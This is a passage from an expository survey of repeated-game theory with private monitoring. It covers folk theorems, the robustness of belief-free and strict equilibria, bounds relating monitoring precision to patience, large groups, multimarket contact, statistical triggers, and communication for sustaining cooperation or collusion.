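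A player's action now reveals something about what the player thinks its partner has counted, so the partner may want to learn from that action, the player from the partner's response, and so on without end. Sugaya prevents this regress by using slightly unreliable messages. A player whose own signals make it confident that its partner is still counting will usually ignore a message to the contrary, since the message is more likely to be wrong than its own inference. A less confident player follows the message. If the message was wrong, the partner has very probably noticed, and adjusts the later punishment so that the player loses nothing by following it. If the partner later behaves unexpectedly, the player attributes this to a misread message and carries on.

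Up to this point, the strategies are only approximately optimal, because a player might still gain a little by deviating. The players remove these gains by using the final reports to adjust each other's future payoffs slightly. Sugaya explains the argument using a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can talk, and the general proof takes up another 38 sections of supplementary material.

In *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) proved a related folk theorem for players who have to learn the state of the world from their private signals.

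### What existence proves

Sugaya's theorem shows that noisy, private evidence does not in itself prevent patient players from cooperating, even if the evidence is also correlated. But, like any folk theorem, it leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium too, and players can reach that equilibrium without solving any of the problems the proof addresses.

The theorem also guarantees only that some discount factor below 1 is high enough, and a proof can require extreme patience. In Matsushima's 2002 construction, a player who is being punished can restore cooperation only if a whole block passes without a single bad event. In the example with 1,000 periods, a player who cooperates throughout would have a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³ of avoiding every bad signal. If the players used bad signals as the event, the reward could offset what a player gives up by cooperating only with an effective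 horizon of about 10²⁵ periods. The count in the table also makes cooperation worthwhile but requires far less patience, so such figures mostly reflect the proof rather than how patient players need to be.

Even the best strategies approach full efficiency slowly as δ approaches 1. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2025) compares games in which everyone sees the signals with games in which only a mediator sees them and privately advises the players. In both cases, if there are finitely many actions and the signals distinguish the players' deviations, the loss from noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ. Halving the loss therefore requires an effective horizon about four times as long. Pooling signals improves this rate by no more than a logarithmic factor. It helps much more in Matsushima's setting, where the strategies cannot shift future payoffs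 from one player to the other.

These theorems hold the signals fixed while δ rises, so they apply when the interest rate falls but not necessarily when periods get shorter. Sugaya offers the result as a benchmark for studying markets like Stigler's and does not present the strategies as a description of how firms behave.

### A simpler equilibrium at a given patience

Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, asked how players could do better without letting δ approach 1. In a *weakly belief-free equilibrium*, a player has to estimate their partner's most recent signal, but their plan is optimal whatever else the partner did and saw in the past. This requirement is weaker than that of a belief-free equilibrium, and it lets players use the correlation between their latest signals.

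Kandori's example is a prisoner's dilemma with g = 0.5 and l = 1/6. Each player cooperates after a good signal and defects after a bad one. When both players cooperate, each sees a bad signal a third of the time. When only one player defects, the most likely outcome, with probability one half, is that the defector sees a good signal and the victim a bad one. In the next period the defector then cooperates while the victim defects, so the victim gains a payoff from the punishment that would have been lost if both had defected.

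At δ = 0.99, one player can start by defecting and the other by cooperating, for average payoffs of 0.643 and 0.629. With the same signals, the two-state strategy gives a player at most 0.43. Kandori's equilibrium also needs no lotteries, and the players strictly prefer to follow it, even after small changes in the payoffs or the signals. The example works for any δ of at least about 0.9895, an effective horizon of 96 periods, so the players don't need to know each other's exact patience. The result of Cavounidis and colleagues concerns conditionally independent signals, so this example does not contradict it.

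## Are the equilibria believable?

In Kandori's example, the players strictly prefer to follow their strategies, but most of the other equilibria that sustain cooperation with private signals require players to be indifferent between actions. In the two-state equilibrium with δ = 0.9 and an error rate of 5 percent, a cooperating player who sees a bad signal begins to defect with probability 0.065. The player would do equally well by defecting for certain or by ignoring the signal, but its partner's willingness to cooperate depends on that exact probability. A small influence that the model leaves out could therefore determine what the player does.

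### Why would an indifferent player punish?

The usual defense of randomizing is *purification*, which John Harsanyi proposed in 1973. Suppose small private shocks make cooperation more attractive in some periods and less attractive in others. A player then nearly always has a strictly best action, but its partner, who doesn't see the shocks, can predict only how often the player will choose each action. An equilibrium is purifiable if equilibria of games with such shocks come arbitrarily close to it as the shocks shrink to zero. Harsanyi showed that a large class of mixed equilibria in one-period games are purifiable.

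In a repeated game, the shocks can break the link between signals and punishments. In Olszewski's strategy, a player cooperates after a good signal and defects with probability 0.41 after a bad one. Whatever signal it saw last period, the player is indifferent between the two actions, because defecting gains it exactly what it expects to lose next period. If a shock makes cooperation worth 0.01 more in half of all periods and 0.01 less in the rest, the player cooperates in the favorable periods and defects in the others, whatever its signals. Its partner can then defect without being punished, so the strategy is no longer an equilibrium.

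Bhaskar and colleagues asked in 2008 which of Ely and Välimäki's equilibria survive such shocks when players see each other's actions perfectly. The two-state strategy needs only one period of memory, because a player's last action reveals its state. For almost every distribution of the shocks, no equilibrium with one-period memory in the game with shocks comes close to this strategy. Their working paper, *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, Second Version*, also shows that if players in the game with shocks can remember the whole past, every *completely mixed* equilibrium (one in which both actions have positive probability after every history) is purifiable.

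Longer memory helps because it lets players treat each other slightly differently depending on earlier events. This can give a player a reason to respond to what it saw, but its partner also needs a reason to keep treating it differently, and that reason has to come from still earlier events. The defense therefore gives up much of the simplicity that made the two-state strategy attractive. It also doesn't cover the strategy exactly as described, since a player in the Good state cooperates for certain.

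The problem also arises when evaluations are private. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024), in *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation*, studied an employer who privately judges a worker's output and decides whether to pay a bonus. In the standard equilibrium, withholding the bonus carries a risk that the relationship ends, so the employer gains nothing by pretending that output was poor. Suppose the relationship is worth 100 to the employer, the bonus is 10, and the relationship ends with probability 10 percent if the employer withholds it. The employer is then indifferent between paying and withholding, so it can base the bonus on output. But if it privately learns that the relationship is worth 101, withholding the bonus saves 10 at an expected loss of 10.1, so it always pays. If the relationship is worth 99, it never pays. In either case the bonus no longer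 depends on effort, so the worker shirks.

They proved that this happens in every purifiable equilibrium where the worker's effort is predictable, provided the shocks persist slightly from one period to the next. It also happens, even if effort is random, when the employer pays bonuses and the parties end the relationship only at the end of fixed blocks of periods. This casts some doubt on the review strategies in the previous section, which also use blocks. The theorem does not cover them, though, because in its model the employer and the worker move in turn and the worker sees whether the employer pays.

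A tie-breaking preference supports the equilibrium only if it depends on the signal in the right way. A slight preference for honesty would, but an employer might instead prefer to reward workers who it believes have worked hard. If the worker always works hard in equilibrium, the employer believes this whatever the output was, and pays regardless.

Sekiguchi's equilibrium, and Bhaskar and Obara's extension of it, avoid this objection because players randomize only at the start. A shock can determine which strategy a player chooses then without changing how that strategy responds to signals. Heller (2017) notes in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that these equilibria are simple to purify, unlike belief-free ones.

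### Shocks combined with limited memory

*An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games* (Pęski, 2012) shows that, under two further assumptions, payoff shocks can rule out cooperation even in equilibria that don't rely on indifference.

The first assumption is that each player has infinitely many possible signals, with no sharp break between them. However a player's signals are divided into two groups, some signal in one group leads to almost the same beliefs about the other players as some signal in the other. Pęski calls such monitoring *connected*. The second assumption is that strategies have a *finite past*, which means that in each period a player sorts everything it has seen into a finite number of categories and bases its plan only on the category.

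Under these assumptions, the players play a stage-game equilibrium in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma with small shocks, they always defect. The result does not depend on how patient they are.

Suppose a firm starts a price war if its monthly sales fall below 1,000 units. If it learns almost the same thing about its rivals from sales of 999 as from sales of 1,000, a price war is almost equally attractive in both cases. A small shock that favors a price war should then lead the firm to start one in both cases or in neither. If the firm's rule treats the two cases differently for a whole range of shocks, the rule is wrong for some of them. The firm could avoid this mistake by adjusting its cutoff to the size of the shock, but it would then need the exact sales figure, which it cannot recover if it records sales only in a finite set of categories. The same argument applies to any cutoff,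 so the firm's plan cannot depend on past sales at all.

Dropping any one of the assumptions allows other equilibria in some games. Pęski constructs examples with a finite number of signals where players strictly prefer to respond to what they saw in the previous period, even with small shocks. The theorem also requires the firm to sort its past before it learns the current shock. If the shock arrives together with the latest sales figure, the theorem no longer excludes strategies that respond to the most recent period.

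Real measurements are finite, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. Pęski measures how far monitoring is from connected on a scale from 0 to 1. If this number is small enough and players use a fixed number of categories, they play close to a stage-game equilibrium. In the standard game at δ = 0.9, the theorem applies only if the number is below about 0.00004, and this threshold falls in proportion to 1 − δ. The theorem therefore does not cover sufficiently patient players with a finite set of signals.

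The theorem also does not apply to public signals, and typically not to conditionally independent ones. The theorem is most troubling for players with correlated signals that vary almost continuously, such as firms comparing detailed sales data. It is unclear whether Sugaya's folk theorem still holds when payoffs are subject to shocks, since its proof relies heavily on belief-free methods.

### A few defectors in the population

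Heller tests whether equilibria survive when a player's partner might be using a different strategy. In the test, members of a large population meet in pairs to play the repeated game. Everyone follows the same strategy until a small group tries another. If that group does better on average, others copy it and the original strategy dies out. An equilibrium strategy S is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other strategy T that does as well against S as S does, S does better against T than T does.

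The two-state strategy fails this test in the standard game. The table gives one player's payoff when δ = 0.9, the error rate is 5 percent, and players using the two-state strategy start in the Good state.

| | Partner uses the two-state strategy | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-state strategy** | 0.972 | −0.324 |
| **Always defect** | 0.972 | 0 |

The two-state strategy and permanent defection do equally well against a two-state partner, because that partner's play makes every reply equally good. Against a defector, the two-state player keeps trying to cooperate and earns less than another defector would. Defectors therefore do better whatever their share of the population, and they gradually take over. Once they have, no other strategy can spread, because the best reply to permanent defection is to defect.

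Heller's general argument covers every belief-free equilibrium. The optimal actions in each period do not depend on private histories, so newcomers can choose among them without looking at their signals and still do as well against the original players as the original players do against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomers defect whenever defection is optimal, so they do better against other newcomers than the original players do.

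Evolutionary stability is a demanding test. The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time, fails it despite predicting average behavior well. Heller therefore also uses a much weaker requirement. An equilibrium fails it only if a sequence of invasions, in which each new strategy displaces the one before, ends at an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only symmetric belief-free equilibrium that passes is permanent defection. In coordination games and many public good games, belief-free equilibria likewise pass only if the players always play a pure equilibrium of the stage game. In hawk-dove games, the result depends on whether the repeated game has any evolutionarily stable strategy, which is unknown for private signals.

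The objection applies to more equilibria than the purification objection does. Heller extends it to Matsushima's and Yamamoto's review strategies and to the strategies in Sugaya's proof. It also applies to Bhaskar and Obara's equilibrium, because a player who is indifferent at the start between the trigger strategy and permanent defection loses nothing by always defecting.

The invasion may be slow, however. When defectors make up 1 percent of the population, they average 0.962 and two-state players average 0.959. The result also depends on which strategies the newcomers play. Against a partner who defects permanently after the first bad signal, a two-state player gets 0.58 and a constant defector gets 0.16. If the newcomers include as many of these punishers as defectors, two-state players do better than defectors. Heller assumes that experiments are so rare that each ends before the next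 begins, which excludes such mixtures.

The population can also represent a player's beliefs about its partner. A player who thinks there is even a small chance that its partner always defects, and is otherwise sure that the partner is using the two-state strategy, strictly prefers to defect. But the test is most relevant where players learn by copying success, and less relevant to two parties who have agreed on a strategy and will deal only with each other.

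Heller also cites a result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that favors belief-free equilibria. They found that generically only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring, where "small" has a stricter sense than it does for the changes in signal probabilities that Kandori's equilibrium tolerates. Heller concludes that the two results together suggest that permanent defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands both kinds of change.

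### Patience that nobody knows exactly

Cavounidis and colleagues require the same strategies to be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. They call this a *Blackwell equilibrium*, after David Blackwell, who used the criterion for decisions by a single person. One reason for this requirement is uncertainty about interest rates or how long a relationship will last. Another is that a player may be a country, a party or a firm whose members differ in patience, and all sufficiently patient members can support such a strategy.

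The requirement has little effect when all players see the same evidence. With perfect monitoring, most of the folk theorem still holds. With public signals, the requirement mainly rules out randomizing, which can make the signals more informative. In one example, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, but a bad signal has probability 0.9 if both players defect. Players who occasionally defect can detect each other's defections more easily, which raises the best symmetric payoff from 0.50 to 0.52 of the full-cooperation payoff. They lose this gain if they don't know δ exactly.

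With private signals, requiring a Blackwell equilibrium can eliminate cooperation entirely. If the signals are conditionally independent and have full support, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

1. Suppose the players do something other than follow a fixed timetable of actions, and take the first period in which a player randomizes or responds to its private history. Until then everyone's actions were fixed, so with independent signals the player's history tells it nothing about the other's. It faces the same problem after every history. If it sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, both must be optimal.
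2. The two actions must then be equally good at every high δ. Write the advantage of defecting as d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …, where d₀ is the difference in today's expected payoff, d₁ the difference in the next period's, and so on. A series of this kind can equal zero throughout an interval of δ only if every term is zero. In particular, d₀ must be zero.
3. In the standard game, defecting always pays 0.5 more today, so d₀ is 0.5. This contradiction means that the players' actions never depend on what they have seen. Cooperation then brings no future reward, and both players always defect.

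Olszewski's strategy illustrates the second step. With an error rate of 5 percent, the advantage of defecting is 0.5 − 0.556δ, which is zero only at δ = 0.9. The proof needs only an interval of possible discount factors, so knowing that δ was between 0.89 and 0.91 would not help the players. Knowing its own δ would not help a player either, because its indifference depends on how its partner punishes, and the partner has to know the player's δ to set the punishment correctly.

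The argument fails in games where today's payoff alone can leave players indifferent between actions. Cavounidis and colleagues give the example of a hawk-dove game with independent signals that are correct 90 percent of the time.

| | The other plays Hawk | The other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 5 |
| **Dove** | 1 | 4 |

In odd periods, both players choose Dove and get 4, although either could get 5 by choosing Hawk instead. In even periods, a player who has just chosen Dove plays Hawk after a hawk signal, and plays Hawk with probability 4/9 after a dove signal. If both chose Dove in the odd period, each therefore plays Hawk with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. Against such an opponent, Hawk and Dove both give an expected payoff of 2.5, so a player is willing to base its choice on its signal, however patient it is.

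A player who chooses Hawk in an odd period gains 1, but its opponent then plays Hawk with probability 17/18. The player's best reply is Dove, which pays about 1.17 instead of 2.5. Choosing Dove in the odd period is better if

4 + 2.5δ ≥ 5 + 1.17δ,

which requires δ to be at least 3/4. (Cavounidis and colleagues print the threshold as 18/23, or about 0.78, but their own inequality gives 18/24.) The strategy works at every higher δ, with an average payoff of about 3.25 for patient players, compared with 2.5 if they always played the stage game's mixed equilibrium.

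In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem depends on conditional independence, which Cavounidis and colleagues call special and "admittedly non-generic". Firms that face the same swings in demand have correlated signals, and Kandori's example shows that correlation can support cooperation at every high δ. But the theorem covers the setting of Matsushima's folk theorem for review strategies, so players there need to know each other's patience exactly.

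Another reply is that small errors about patience matter little. If a player's δ is 0.91 and its partner has assumed 0.9, cooperating is better than defecting by only about 0.006 of a period's payoff from mutual cooperation. A player who follows the strategy out of habit, or because it agreed to, therefore loses very little. This is a reasonable defense, but it relies on habit or agreement to make the player punish.

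Random payoff shocks might also change the result, since players are then rarely exactly indifferent and the proof no longer applies directly. Cavounidis and colleagues leave open which equilibria survive with both payoff shocks and uncertain patience.

### Equilibria with strict incentives

Players who strictly prefer to follow their strategies have a margin of safety against small disturbances. The table shows how the main constructions fare.

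| Construction | Small payoff shocks | A few defectors | Patience not known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state strategy | Fails with one-period memory | Fails | Fails |
| Review strategies with independent signals | Unsettled | Fails | Fails |
| Trigger strategy with a doubtful start | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Strict equilibrium with bounded recall, almost-public signals | Survives | Survives | Survives over a range of δ |
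| Kandori's example with correlated signals | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The first column assumes a finite number of signals, so that Pęski's theorem does not apply.

The range in the fourth row can be narrow. In Mailath and Morris's example, players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. With a public signal, this is an equilibrium only for δ between about 0.67 and 0.77. Below that range, players defect when they are supposed to cooperate. Above it, a player who is supposed to defect would rather cooperate, because cooperating makes a good signal more likely and a good signal ends the punishment.

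Cavounidis and colleagues extend such ranges of discount factors with a public lottery that sometimes restarts the game, like the one Bhaskar and Obara used. If the players in Mailath and Morris's example restart with probability 0.25, their effective discount factor is 0.75δ, which stays within the range for every δ above 0.89. At δ = 0.93, each player averages about 1.73 out of a possible 2. Since the incentives are strict, the same should hold if the players' signals are private but close enough to public.

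All of these strict equilibria need correlated signals. Heller finds that when signals are conditionally independent, every known way of sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without communication fails even the weaker stability test, but leaves open whether a new one could pass. If none can, firms whose signals are nearly independent would have to communicate to collude stably, which would give antitrust authorities a reason to focus on what firms tell each other.

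## How precise monitoring must be for a given patience

The folk theorems take the signals as given and show that some discount factor is high enough. In practice, the parties often have little control over how patient they are, but they can decide how much to spend on watching each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that connects the two. If every signal is possible after every action, then in every Nash equilibrium

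gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The limit applies to every equilibrium, including any not yet discovered, whether signals are public or private.

### What the terms measure

All three terms are averages over the whole game, with each period given its usual discount weight.

The *gain* is how much a player's payoff per period would rise if it switched to another action and nobody reacted. The gain is 0.5 for a player who is supposed to cooperate in every period of the standard game.

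*Detectability* measures how far the switch shifts the probabilities of the signals. For each signal, take the difference between its probability after compliance and after a breach, square it, and divide by the probability after compliance. The sum over all signals is the *chi-squared divergence*. For a signal that is either good or bad, it equals

(β − α)² / [α(1 − α)].

*Payoff variance* is the variance of the player's stage-game payoffs in equilibrium. It would be zero if both players cooperated in every period, and the limit would then allow no gain. Players who are tempted to defect and have only noisy evidence therefore cannot cooperate in every period. A player who always cooperates has a payoff variance of 0.1 if its partner defects in just under 5 percent of periods.

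Suppose a bad signal has probability 0.05 after compliance and 0.06 after a breach. Detectability is 0.0001/0.0475, or about 0.0021. With a gain of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, the limit becomes

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.5² / (0.0021 × 0.1) ≈ 1,190.

Since δ/(1 − δ) is one less than the effective horizon, the player must care about roughly the next 1,190 periods. If a period is a week, this is 23 years, and a player who discounts the future at more than about 4.5 percent a year is too impatient. The table shows the same calculation for better signals, with α kept at 0.05.

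| Detection rate β | Detectability | Minimum δ/(1 − δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.0021 | 1,190 |
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 48 |
| 0.50 | 4.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 0.15 |

The required patience falls with the square of the difference between α and β. The difference is five times as large in the second row as in the first, so the required patience is one twenty-fifth as large. In the last row, the signals are so good that the limit is weaker than the condition for perfect monitoring and adds no further requirement. That condition is that δ is at least one third, or equivalently that δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.5.

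### The blind game

Private histories make it hard to describe the equilibria of these games, so Sugaya and Wolitzky studied an easier game, the *blind game*, in which the players see no signals. A neutral mediator sees all the signals, but not the players' actions, and privately recommends an action to each player in every period.

The mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game by recommending to each player the action it would have taken after seeing its own signals. The players have no reason to disobey, since they know less than in the original game and so have fewer ways to deviate profitably. A limit on the blind game is therefore also a limit on every game with the same signals, whoever sees them. The figures in the table depend only on the combined information in all the signals.

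The proof has three steps.

1. A player who deviates gains something today, so it must expect to lose at least as much later. Only the signals connect the two, so the player's future payoff has to vary with them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected loss is at most the square root of detectability times the variance of the future payoff. Each period's signals must therefore create a minimum amount of variance.
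2. These amounts add up from period to period. But the future consists of ordinary stage-game payoffs, which vary only so much, and this limits the total.
3. Averaging over periods gives the limit in terms of the average gain, detectability and variance.

The second step accounts for the square root. Earlier limits applied to each history separately and allowed a player's whole future to depend on a single signal, which can happen in one period but not in all of them. In a review strategy, for example, more patient players can use a longer block, but each signal is then less likely to decide the review. Quadrupling the effective horizon only doubles the largest gain the players can deter.

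### Meeting the limit is not enough

Cooperation can be impossible even when the players satisfy the limit. One reason is that detectability can be high even when a breach rarely produces a bad signal. If a bad signal has probability 0.0001 after compliance and 0.01 after a breach, detectability is about 1, and with the same gain and variance the limit only requires δ/(1 − δ) to be at least 2.6. But a breach goes unnoticed 99 percent of the time, and a joint punishment can take away at most the whole value of the relationship, so two players who rely on joint punishment need an effective horizon of about 50 periods.

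For public signals, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a partial converse. If each player's conduct has its own independent signal, and no signal is too rare relative to 1 − δ, then cooperation is possible when the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ is high enough. The gap between the two results can be wide. In a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1 and very short periods, a ratio of at least 2 is necessary for the players to get a payoff of 0.9 each, and a ratio of 339 is sufficient.

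They have no such converse for private signals. They conjecture that one holds if a mediator helps the players, but expect the proof to be much longer. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the block strategy described earlier gave each player 0.95 in the standard game at an effective horizon of about 1,900 periods. The limit rules out such payoffs only for horizons below about 38 periods. We don't know whether other strategies could achieve such payoffs at horizons in between.

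### Checking more often

Once periods are short, checking more often does little to make up for weak monitoring. Halving the period length lets players react sooner and doubles δ/(1 − δ), but it also halves detectability, so the product of the two hardly changes and neither does the limit.

Checking more often can harm players who punish each other jointly. Suppose two players see a public indicator with normally distributed noise, and a breach that lasts a week shifts the week's total by two standard deviations. As the period between checks gets shorter, the effect of a breach shrinks faster than the noise. The table gives the best symmetric payoff in the standard game at an interest rate of 5 percent a year, when the players choose the best threshold for punishment.

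| Players act and observe | Shift from a breach, in standard deviations | Best symmetric payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 2 | 1.00 |
| Every day | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Every hour | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Every minute | 0.02 | 0 |

A breach that lasts only a minute barely changes the chance of crossing any threshold that triggers punishment, so almost every punishment is a false alarm. Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that collusion is impossible when firms act very frequently and the noise is of this kind. Pearce and colleagues found that a lower interest rate always helps partners cooperate, but that when the rate is already low, shortening the periods of play or the delay before information arrives makes cooperation harder.

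The players can avoid this problem by letting evidence build up over a longer period before they respond. They can also use separate signals about each player to shift payoffs from the suspect to the victim, as in the partial converse. With signals as good as those in the table, players in Sugaya and Wolitzky's version of the prisoner's dilemma could each get about 0.97 even if they acted every minute.

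The kind of evidence matters too. Some breaches are detected through occasional incidents, such as accidents or leaks. Suppose incidents are ten times as frequent after a breach. As the period gets shorter, the false-alarm and detection rates fall in proportion, and the best symmetric payoff stays about the same.

### Large groups

When many players share one noisy signal, each of them has little effect on it. Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman, in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measured this effect with *differential privacy*, a concept that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. Signals are differentially private if one player's action can change the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount γ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no player in equilibrium ever passes up a gain of more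 than

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

Suppose an inspector checks 10 randomly chosen members of a group of 1,000 each period and publishes what they did, so that ε is 0 and γ is 0.01. At δ = 0.9, the threat of punishment can deter a member only from deviations that gain them at most 0.09. In a market where firms see only a noisy price, each firm's influence on the price shrinks as the number of firms grows. With enough firms, all of them behave almost as if they would never meet again. The result also covers private signals.

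This limit applies to each history separately, so it is often weaker than the square-root limit. For the signal with error rates of 0.05 and 0.06, cooperation in the standard game requires an effective horizon of only about 26 periods under this limit.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, asked how much information a group needs as it grows. In their introductory example, everyone sees a single public signal that is good if all members cooperated and bad otherwise. If nobody makes mistakes, this signal is enough for a group of any size. But suppose each member defects by accident 1 percent of the time. In a group of 100, the signal depends on what one member does only if the other 99 make no mistake, which happens 37 percent of the time. In a group of 1,000, the probability is about 1 in 23,000.

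The *channel capacity* of a signal is the most that one period's signal can reduce uncertainty about what everyone did. If each player's actions are subject to some independent noise, cooperation is impossible when the channel capacity per player is much smaller than 1 − δ. A market price has about the same capacity however many firms there are, so cooperation requires the effective horizon to grow at least in proportion to the number of firms. Ratings of individual sellers on an online marketplace don't have this problem, because each additional seller adds another rating.

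Random audits that publish each member's conduct with some probability are close to the best use of a given monitoring capacity. With such audits, patient players can cooperate under conditions only somewhat stricter than those the impossibility result shows to be necessary, and the gap is a factor that grows with the logarithm of the group's size.

Collective punishments such as price wars perform far worse. Suppose a group punishes everyone if too few members produce good results. As the group grows, a failure is less likely to be due to any one member, unless the group sets the standard so low that it almost never fails. With a standard that low, the group would need an enormous punishment to deter anyone, and the effective horizon would have to grow exponentially with the number of members.

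Real organizations seem to avoid this. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is a government-backed cartel whose more than 7,000 members make over 90 percent of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors each producer's sales and can search sugar shacks, impound syrup, impose fines and, ultimately, seize a farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that fear of a price war does not appear to be why its members comply.

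A large group can also fail to cooperate because information is spread among its members. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) studied players who meet random partners, some of whom may never cooperate. If the players are anonymous, cooperation is impossible in large groups. Knowing everyone's identity helps little, because the effective horizon must still grow at least as fast as the square root of the group's size. Splitting into smaller groups can restore cooperation, but the members then miss some opportunities to trade.

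### Evidence from several markets

Two firms that compete in several markets can pool their evidence and respond to a breach in one market with punishment in all of them. Suppose the firms play the standard game in six markets, with the weak signal from the first table and errors that are independent across markets. If payoffs in all six markets rise and fall together, the minimum δ/(1 − δ) drops from about 1,190 to about 200.

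Whether firms benefit from meeting in several markets depends on what they observe. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, note that meeting in several identical markets can raise the best payoff per market when signals are public, but not when monitoring is perfect. They constructed a belief-free strategy that achieves this gain with private signals.

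Their strategy divides the markets into two groups. A firm normally cooperates in every market, and when it punishes, it defects only in the second group. Each bad signal from the second group makes punishment somewhat more likely. Bad signals from the first group matter only if every market in that group produces one. With three markets in the first group and an error rate of 20 percent, that happens by accident less than 1 percent of the time.

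Under the all-or-nothing rule, defecting in one market of the first group affects whether the firm is punished only if the signals in all the group's other markets are bad. This is least likely when the firm cooperates in those markets, so the first defection is the most tempting. A strategy that deters it therefore also deters defection in several markets.

With two markets, the new strategy never does better than playing the two-state strategy separately in each. With enough markets it can do better, but the gains are modest. Iwasaki and colleagues calculated payoffs for six markets with g = l = 0.1. At δ = 0.7, the new strategy improved payoffs by between 0.87 and 4.75 percent, but it was an equilibrium only if signals were correct between 64 and 83 percent of the time. When signals were correct 80 percent of the time, for example, the payoff per market was 0.976 instead of 0.967. At δ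 = 0.9, the two-state strategy generally did better.

### Statistical tests as triggers

Since players learn about breaches from noisy data, they could use a statistical test to decide when to punish. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to choose each action with a certain probability. They see each other's actions but not the probabilities used. A player who agreed to cooperate 80 percent of the time and defects three times in a row may have cheated or may have followed the agreement.

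The players continually test whether each other's actions are consistent with the agreement, and they switch to permanent punishment if a test rejects this. Sufficiently patient players can approximate any payoffs covered by the folk theorem this way, under a definition of equilibrium that ignores very unlikely histories. Capitaine and colleagues compare the approach to the Athlete Biological Passport, under which anti-doping authorities punish an athlete once the accumulated data make clean behavior sufficiently unlikely.

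One of the two proposed kinds of test keeps a running score of the evidence against a player. The score starts at 1, and its expected value never rises above 1 while the player complies. If players punish only when the score reaches 20, the probability of a false punishment over the entire game is at most 5 percent. By contrast, a trigger strategy with a fixed false-alarm rate is certain to punish an innocent player eventually. The test also detects a player who permanently switches to different probabilities, within a finite time on average, but it does not deter temporary cheating.

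The second test divides the game into blocks and examines the actions in each block separately. It deters every kind of deviation, and the threat remains credible after every public history. But unlike the first test, it does not limit the risk of false punishment over the whole game. If the risk is 1 percent per block, the chance of at least one false punishment in 100 blocks is 63 percent.

| | Running score | Separate blocks |
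|---|---|---|
| Limits false punishments over the whole game | Yes | No |
| Deters temporary as well as permanent deviations | No | Yes |
| Equilibrium | Nash | Subgame perfect |

When no signal proves a breach, a better test cannot remove this trade-off. If the total risk of false punishment is at most 5 percent, the remaining risk must shrink toward zero as the game goes on. Compliant players' future payoffs then hardly vary with the signals. The first step of Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof shows that a player can then eventually cheat for one period with almost no expected loss in future payoff.

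Capitaine and colleagues consider only public evidence and strategies that depend on it. Players with private signals would each run the test on different data, so they could again disagree about when to start punishing.

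## Communication, audits and secrecy

Players with private signals cannot agree on when to punish because none of them knows what the others have seen. Suppose instead that every player announces its signal after each period, and that future play depends only on the announcements. Everyone hears the same announcements, so the players always agree on whether a punishment is due, and the methods for games with public signals apply.

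*Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) and *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) developed this idea without relying on any way to check the announcements. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them. Matsushima and Kandori had secret price cuts in mind.

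### Why would a player report truthfully?

Suppose two players with independent signals agree to defect for a while if either announces a bad signal. A player who has cooperated and then sees a bad signal is certain the signal is a false alarm, as in the two-period game with trigger strategies. Announcing it would start a punishment that hurts both players, so the player announces a good signal instead. Its partner expects this false announcement and therefore defects.

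If the accused player has to compensate the player who reports a bad signal, the reporting player gains by announcing one in every period, whatever signal they observed.

Both problems disappear if a player's report affects only the others' future. Take three firms, A, B and C, with false-alarm rate α = 0.1 and detection rate β = 0.6. A sees a signal about B's conduct, B about C's, and C about A's. When A announces a bad signal, B pays a fine to C. A's announcement doesn't change what A pays or receives, so A has no reason to lie. Cheating gains B 0.5 but raises its chance of being fined from 0.1 to 0.6, so any fine above 1 deters it. As with the earlier two-player fines, the money stays within the group, so each firm still averages the full payoff of 1.

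Matsushima and Kandori's folk theorems require at least three players because, for any two players, the others must be able to tell from their signals whether one of the two has deviated and which one. The group can then shift payoffs from that player to the other. *Sufficient communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring* extends the result to more settings by having players disclose all the private information that could influence their future play.

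With only two players, no third party can receive the fine. If the accuser receives it, he or she will lie. If nobody receives it, false alarms reduce the players' total payoff, as they do under joint punishment. With the signals above, this loss would average 0.1 per player per period.

### Waiting before reporting

Compte showed that players can reduce this waste by delaying their reports. Suppose two players keep their signals private for a block of T periods and then announce them all at once. A player suffers a penalty only if its partner's signals were bad in every period of the block. This happens with probability αᵀ if the player always cooperated, and with probability βαᵀ⁻¹ if it defected once. The table gives the penalty that just deters one defection in the standard game, ignoring discounting within the block.

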